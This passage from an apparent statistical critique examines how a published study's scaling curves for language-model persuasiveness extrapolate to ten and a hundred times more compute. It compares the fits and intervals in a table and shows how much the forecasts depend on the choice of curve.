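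The argument for a ceiling is mainly that both commercial models already had perfect scores on task completion. It holds only if larger models have no other way of becoming more persuasive.

The PNAS version is more careful. The preprint's abstract says larger models "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of single messages, while the PNAS abstract says they "may not much increase" it. The new title also fits more shapes, since a logarithmic line and a curve approaching a ceiling both have diminishing returns.

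The shape of the curve matters for forecasts. According to Bocconi University, the researchers compared several curves, and the best-fitting one predicts a gain of less than 1 point from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters, a tenfold increase beyond the data. The logarithmic line, fitted to the same 24 models, predicts a gain of 2.9 points, about three times as much.

The data give limited grounds for choosing between a straight line, a ceiling and a sudden rise. If the true curve followed the line up to 70 billion parameters and then went flat, the two commercial models would lie 1.8 points below the line. The standard error of their average is about 0.9 points once true differences between models are included, and refitting the line would shrink the gap. The sizes of the two commercial models are also assumed.

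### Ten and a hundred times more compute

For conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues predict gains of 1.59 points from ten times the compute of the leading models and 3.19 points from a hundred times. The second prediction extends the fitted line two orders of magnitude beyond data that span 4.8. The uncertainty from the slope doubles along with the predicted gain, so the 95% interval at a hundred times the compute runs from about 2.1 to 4.3 points.

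That interval assumes the line stays straight, and it covers only the average model on the line. If developer post-trained models vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as the earlier calculation suggested, the interval for one new model's gain over the current average widens to roughly 0 to 6 points.

The choice of curve matters about as much. The next table gives the predicted gains in points, with 95% intervals for the three straight lines. The last row uses the unweighted curve with a squared term and starts from Llama 405B, the largest chat-tuned model.

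| Curve | Ten times the compute | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled line | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) | 3.2 (2.1 to 4.3) |
| Chat-tuned line | 1.8 (1.4 to 2.3) | 3.7 (2.8 to 4.5) |
| Developer post-trained line | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.9) | 0.6 (−2.4 to 3.7) |
| Chat-tuned curve with a squared term | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The squared-term curve peaks at about 150 times the compute of Llama 405B and then predicts that larger models become less persuasive, so it is not a serious forecast. But it fits the ten models slightly better than the straight line does, and at a hundred times the compute it predicts about a third of the gain that the chat-tuned line predicts.

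The developer post-trained line is fitted to commercial models, but it forecasts them imprecisely. At a hundred times the compute, its interval includes both a loss of 2 points and a gain larger than the pooled forecast. None of these intervals accounts for a change in post-training like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o.
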